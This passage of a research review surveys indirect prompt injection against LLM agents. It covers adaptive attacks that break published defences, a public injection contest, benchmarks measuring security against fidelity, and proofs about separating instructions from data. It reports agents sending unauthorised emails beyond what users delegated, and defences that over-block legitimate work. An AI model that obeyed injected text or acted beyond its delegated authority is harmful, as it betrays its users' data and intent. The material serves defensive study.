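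| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool output | above 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning | all cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tuning | 96% |
| ProtectAI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers that screen text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that screens text | 71% |
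| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a test task | all cases tested |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a neutral request and compares the tool calls | 95% |

Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported about 2%. Adapted attacks succeeded 98% and 100% of the time against the two jailbreak defences, which did no better than the rest. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already found the same pattern with eight defences, each of which failed more than half the time. In the more recent *AutoDojo*, one filter stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of adapted attacks got past it, and 64% did so in tasks where the user had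 left the choice of action open.

Fixed test sets overstate security partly because they are small and public. Developers often train a defence on examples much like those in the test, and the test's attacks were written to beat earlier models. A new attacker need not use similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

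A failed automated attack is also weak evidence that a defence is secure. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The attacker in the study had large computing resources and, in the tests of filters, access to the filter's own confidence score, so these rates do not predict what will happen to an ordinary inbox. The study tested whether someone could break each defence but did not measure the resources required, and the benchmarks differ too much to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

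None of the 12 defences changes the embeddings, gates attention or steers activations while the model runs, and none uses fixed rules to decide which tool calls are allowed. The attention gates and CounterSteer did better than these 12 when their own developers ran adaptive tests, although a white-box attack could still beat the gates.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered tool calling, coding and operating a computer through its screen. Contestants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, and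 had to use it to make the model take a particular harmful action. In 34 scenarios, the model's final reply also had to meet conditions such as giving the user no sign of the attack.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded most often in tool calling (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%).

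Even the lowest of these rates can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. The rates count every attempt, including people's early experiments, and successes continued at a roughly steady pace throughout the contest. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The actual chance depended heavily on the scenario, since nobody beat Opus in 24 of the 37.

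Contestants also knew more than most attackers would, because they could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That claim seems too strong, because more skilled contestants or a longer contest might have produced higher rates.

The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Only 2.5% of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had originally worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had originally worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. Testing a defence on a weak model may therefore reveal little about how well it would work on a strong one.

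Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. In this contest, more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was not statistically significant. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are. Of the rerun attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% against its predecessor.

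All of these models are now old. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### What developers report

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, can include tests of the models and their safeguards, but the attack success rates they report mean little without the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the card Anthropic released in February 2026 breaks down attack success by type of agent, number of attempts and use of safeguards. For a model operating a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

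Newer models resist injection better. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result yet on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, was even more robust against indirect injection. But ranking first on a benchmark doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

Outside tests allow a fairer comparison between developers because every model faces the same attacks. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) injected questions or orders into tool outputs in 252 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 obeyed none of them, so attack success did not distinguish the three models. The study also measured what each model did with the text it had refused to obey.

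### Processing the text or leaving it out

A model can avoid obeying an injected instruction by treating it as data or by leaving it out, and both count as a failed attack. The omission may be harmless in a summary, but a translation that skips a sentence because it looks like an instruction is wrong.

Hermon and colleagues built their benchmark, SecFid, so that a model's answer shows whether it obeyed an inserted sentence, processed it as data or ignored it. In one example, the task is to list all the universities named in a text, and the inserted sentence is a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the sentence. If it adds Stanford to its list, it has processed the sentence as data, and if Stanford is missing, it has ignored it. Security is the share of answers in which the model doesn't obey the inserted sentence, and fidelity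 is the share in which it doesn't ignore it.

None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting did well on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, at 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. Meta SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. More reasoning generally improved security and left fidelity about the same. The table shows the effect of four defences on Llama 3.1 8B.

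| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both obey a sentence and process it, and some answers fit no category.)

DefensiveTokens and Meta SecAlign performed almost equally well on attack success, but DefensiveTokens made the model ignore the inserted sentence more than half the time, about twice as often as Meta SecAlign did. ASIDE's fidelity score of 75.3% overstates its performance, since over a third of its answers matched neither the "processed" nor the "ignored" result.

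The three commercial models with perfect security in the tool-use scenarios also differed in fidelity: Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.6%, GPT-5.4 67.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 53.2%. The 70B Meta SecAlign model scored only 31.7%, compared with 44.0% for the undefended Llama.

Some of this loss seems reversible. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller Meta SecAlign model further, so that it would prefer processing instructions in the data as text to ignoring them, and ignoring them to obeying them. On document editing, a task they had kept out of the training, the share of these instructions processed as data rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and the model still obeyed fewer than 1% of them. The study used only fixed attacks, so it doesn't show whether the retrained model would resist an attack adapted to it.

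Where a sentence remains ambiguous, the right choice depends on what each mistake costs. If *C*(drop) is the cost of dropping a harmless sentence and *C*(obey) the cost of letting a malicious one through, a system should drop the sentence when the probability that it is malicious exceeds

*τ* = *C*(drop) / ( *C*(drop) + *C*(obey) ).

A model should drop a sentence when the probability that it is an injected instruction exceeds a threshold, *τ*, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For an assistant that can move money, obeying an injected instruction might do 99 times as much harm as dropping a legitimate sentence. Then *τ* is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and the assistant should drop anything even slightly suspicious. For a translator, dropping a legitimate sentence might do nine times as much harm as letting an injected one through, so *τ* is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. No single threshold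 suits both, even if the model judges the probabilities perfectly.

### When the task needs outside instructions

AgentDyn measures a related drawback, which is that defences can make a model ignore helpful instructions in outside content. Li and colleagues tested ten defences on it. Their results for spotlighting, ProtectAI, DRIFT and CaMeL appear near the start, and the table gives the other six. All use GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks and 37.8% of attacks succeeded.

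| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

The tool filter removed some tools at the start that were needed later. Progent had preserved utility on AgentDojo, but AgentDyn gives the assistant about 33 tools per task instead of 20, and its tasks are longer. Progent's permission mistakes accumulated over these tasks until it blocked almost everything useful. PIGuard mistook helpful instructions for attacks.

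Li and colleagues told every assistant to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because assistants that stopped to ask left their tasks incomplete. This puts the stricter systems at a disadvantage, because the test can't measure the benefit of asking the user when a call breaks a rule.

Li and colleagues conclude that training such as Meta SecAlign's is the most practical approach. In their tests, Meta SecAlign struck the best balance between utility and security, with far higher utility than the undefended Llama. But Shilov and colleagues measured a much smaller utility gain on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues also beat Meta SecAlign 96% of the time on AgentDojo using adaptive attacks, so its balance of utility and security holds only against attackers who don't adapt.

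### A proof about shared embeddings

If defences keep failing under pressure, the cause may lie in the design of the models themselves. Pant, Lohani and Kumar argue this in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, where they prove a limit for any model that meets three conditions:

- Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same embeddings and layers.
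- No mechanism beyond the attacker's reach keeps their effects on the model's behaviour apart.
- The model's decisions, such as whether to call a tool or refuse, come from those same layers.

An ordinary chat model with a chat template meets all three. The security property they study is "semantic-faithful control", which requires that the wording of untrusted text make no difference to such decisions. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, and let *u* and *u*′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning for the task. Then

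if *u* ≡ *u*′, then *C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′),

where *C* gives the probability of each decision. For example, putting the same email into different words should not change the probability that the assistant forwards a bank statement.

The proof has three steps.

1. The model can't always tell where a piece of text came from. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and *V* measures how far apart their representations are, from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then even the best possible guess about the source is wrong with probability ½(1 − *V*). If *V* is 0.8, that is 10%. A word has the same embedding whoever wrote it, so *V* is below 1 at the input.
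2. Untrusted text influences the decision, because attention gives it some weight. A model that gave it none couldn't use the text at all.
3. Training covers a finite number of wordings, but the same meaning can have an unlimited number. Correct behaviour on the first group doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

So training alone can't guarantee the property. This is a fairly modest result, because the property could still hold without a guarantee. The last lines of the proof conclude that it does fail for some pair of texts, which doesn't follow from the third step. In the paper's own small test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful requests under all five kinds of injection, though the wording and length of their replies changed.

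The property also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every stranger's order, however worded, would satisfy it perfectly. An email's wording could also slightly change the probability of a legitimate tool call, which would violate the property even in a model that never obeyed strangers. The theorem is therefore about consistency, and its proof does not by itself establish the paper's further claim that nobody can perfectly prevent prompt injection in these models.

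The first step is weaker for later layers, where the paper assumes without proof that the representations overlap. The paper treats role markers as forgeable by an attacker, but a careful tokeniser never produces a reserved token from untrusted text. Zverev and colleagues could also use probes to identify the role reliably after several layers of an ordinary model.

### Do rotated embeddings or gates escape the proof?

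Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an early example of a design that escapes their theorem, because nothing in the text can change which tokens ASIDE rotates. But their own condition for escaping the theorem is stricter, requiring that the label survive every layer and that attention be unable to alter it. ASIDE applies its rotation only at the input, and Zverev and colleagues found that training partly undid it. AIR supplies the label again at every layer, but attention still mixes information from labelled tokens.

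Attention gates also rely on labels that an attacker can't forge. The theorem exempts masks that completely block untrusted text from reaching the decision. But these gates never close fully, so the second step of the proof applies. The third step also applies, because the gates learn their settings from a finite set of examples.

Escaping the theorem wouldn't make a model secure, since simple attacks still beat ASIDE. CaMeL and similar systems come closest to a complete barrier by moving the decision about tool calls outside the model that reads the email. Pant and colleagues also exempt such systems from the theorem.

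Some researchers compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, an old class of flaw in which data written to a computer's memory ends up running as code. Containing buffer overflows took about three decades of partly effective protections, including memory that hardware marks as non-executable. The researchers advise assuming that injections will sometimes succeed, using several defences and limiting the damage an assistant can do.

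### When the same email can be genuine or forged

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that separating instructions from data is the right goal. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. Whether the assistant should act depends on whether the approval is real. A defence that disregards such statements because they come from outside will also disregard genuine approvals.

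Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what conditions it may pass. For example, it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about an illness, but usually not for the doctor to tell the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply this theory to an assistant's actions, where the conditions include what the user has delegated.

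Their proof compares two situations that look the same to the assistant. Suppose Ana, to whom the user has delegated authority, writes that a client has a new address and asks for the minutes to go there. In one situation this is true. In the other, someone has taken over Ana's account. If nothing the assistant can check distinguishes them, it must send the minutes with the same probability *p* in both. It makes a mistake with probability *p* when the email is forged and 1 − *p* when it is genuine, and

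*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

If a forged request to send the minutes looks identical to a genuine one, an assistant that sends them 30% of the time will fall for 30% of the forgeries and block 70% of the genuine requests. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The same argument would apply to a human secretary.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that the result is conditional. They don't prove that such a pair of situations exists in every application, and a phone call to Ana would distinguish these two. The equation also doesn't account for how common each situation is. If forgeries are rare and easy to correct, acting on nearly every request may be sensible. Hermon and colleagues' threshold involves the same trade-off.

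### How well do models judge context?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether models can make these judgements. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in a single clause. In one version the clause claims that the assistant already has permission to act, and in the other it is neutral. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should never have sent anything, but Llama 3.3 70B sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the claim and 49.8% without it. For Meta SecAlign the figures were 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim made little difference, so the main failure was that both models did more than the user had asked, and defensive training made this worse.

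In a stronger test, an attacking model revised its emails based on how Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded. The attacker could change only the email, and its revisions mainly misrepresented what the user had authorised. The revised emails led Claude to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Without further changes, the best revised emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

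Models also made mistakes about delegation when nobody was attacking them. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's message asked for something the user had authorised and for an email the user had not approved, to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside emails needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

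Experience with the same sender also helped. In a separate set of 300 scenarios, the models carried out 30% to 36% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. After one to ten legitimate requests from the same sender, the rate fell to between 7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 24.5% (GPT-5.4). But an attacker who can influence those early exchanges could use them to make a later request seem normal.

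### The case for a hard boundary

Someone who favours a strict boundary could also cite several of these results as support. In the tests where the user wanted only a summary, switching off the send tool would have prevented every unauthorised email. The developer's instructions in those tests let the assistant send email whenever it judged this appropriate. On this view, the failures show that models judge this poorly, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them.

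In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness. They therefore call for not only better training but also systems that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

The refund example is harder for a strict boundary to handle because the assistant has to act on something it reads. Defenders of the boundary can reply that ordinary code should check the approval, so that the assistant doesn't have to treat the email itself as authorization. The code could look for the approval in the department's own records, or accept it only from an authenticated account, much as ROPE accepts a payment address only from certain sources. This works only if such a record exists and the application can reach it. Otherwise, the application may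 refuse legitimate requests, as ROPE did with genuine electricity bills.

The two positions are closer than the title of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper suggests. The researchers accept that separating instructions from data is justified for simple uses, and in one of their proposals the model judges the context while a separate layer checks claims against the facts. They disagree with defenders of a boundary mainly about claims that no such layer can check, which they expect to become more common as agents work with less supervision. A designer who prefers the boundary can leave such cases to the user, but this makes the assistant less autonomous.
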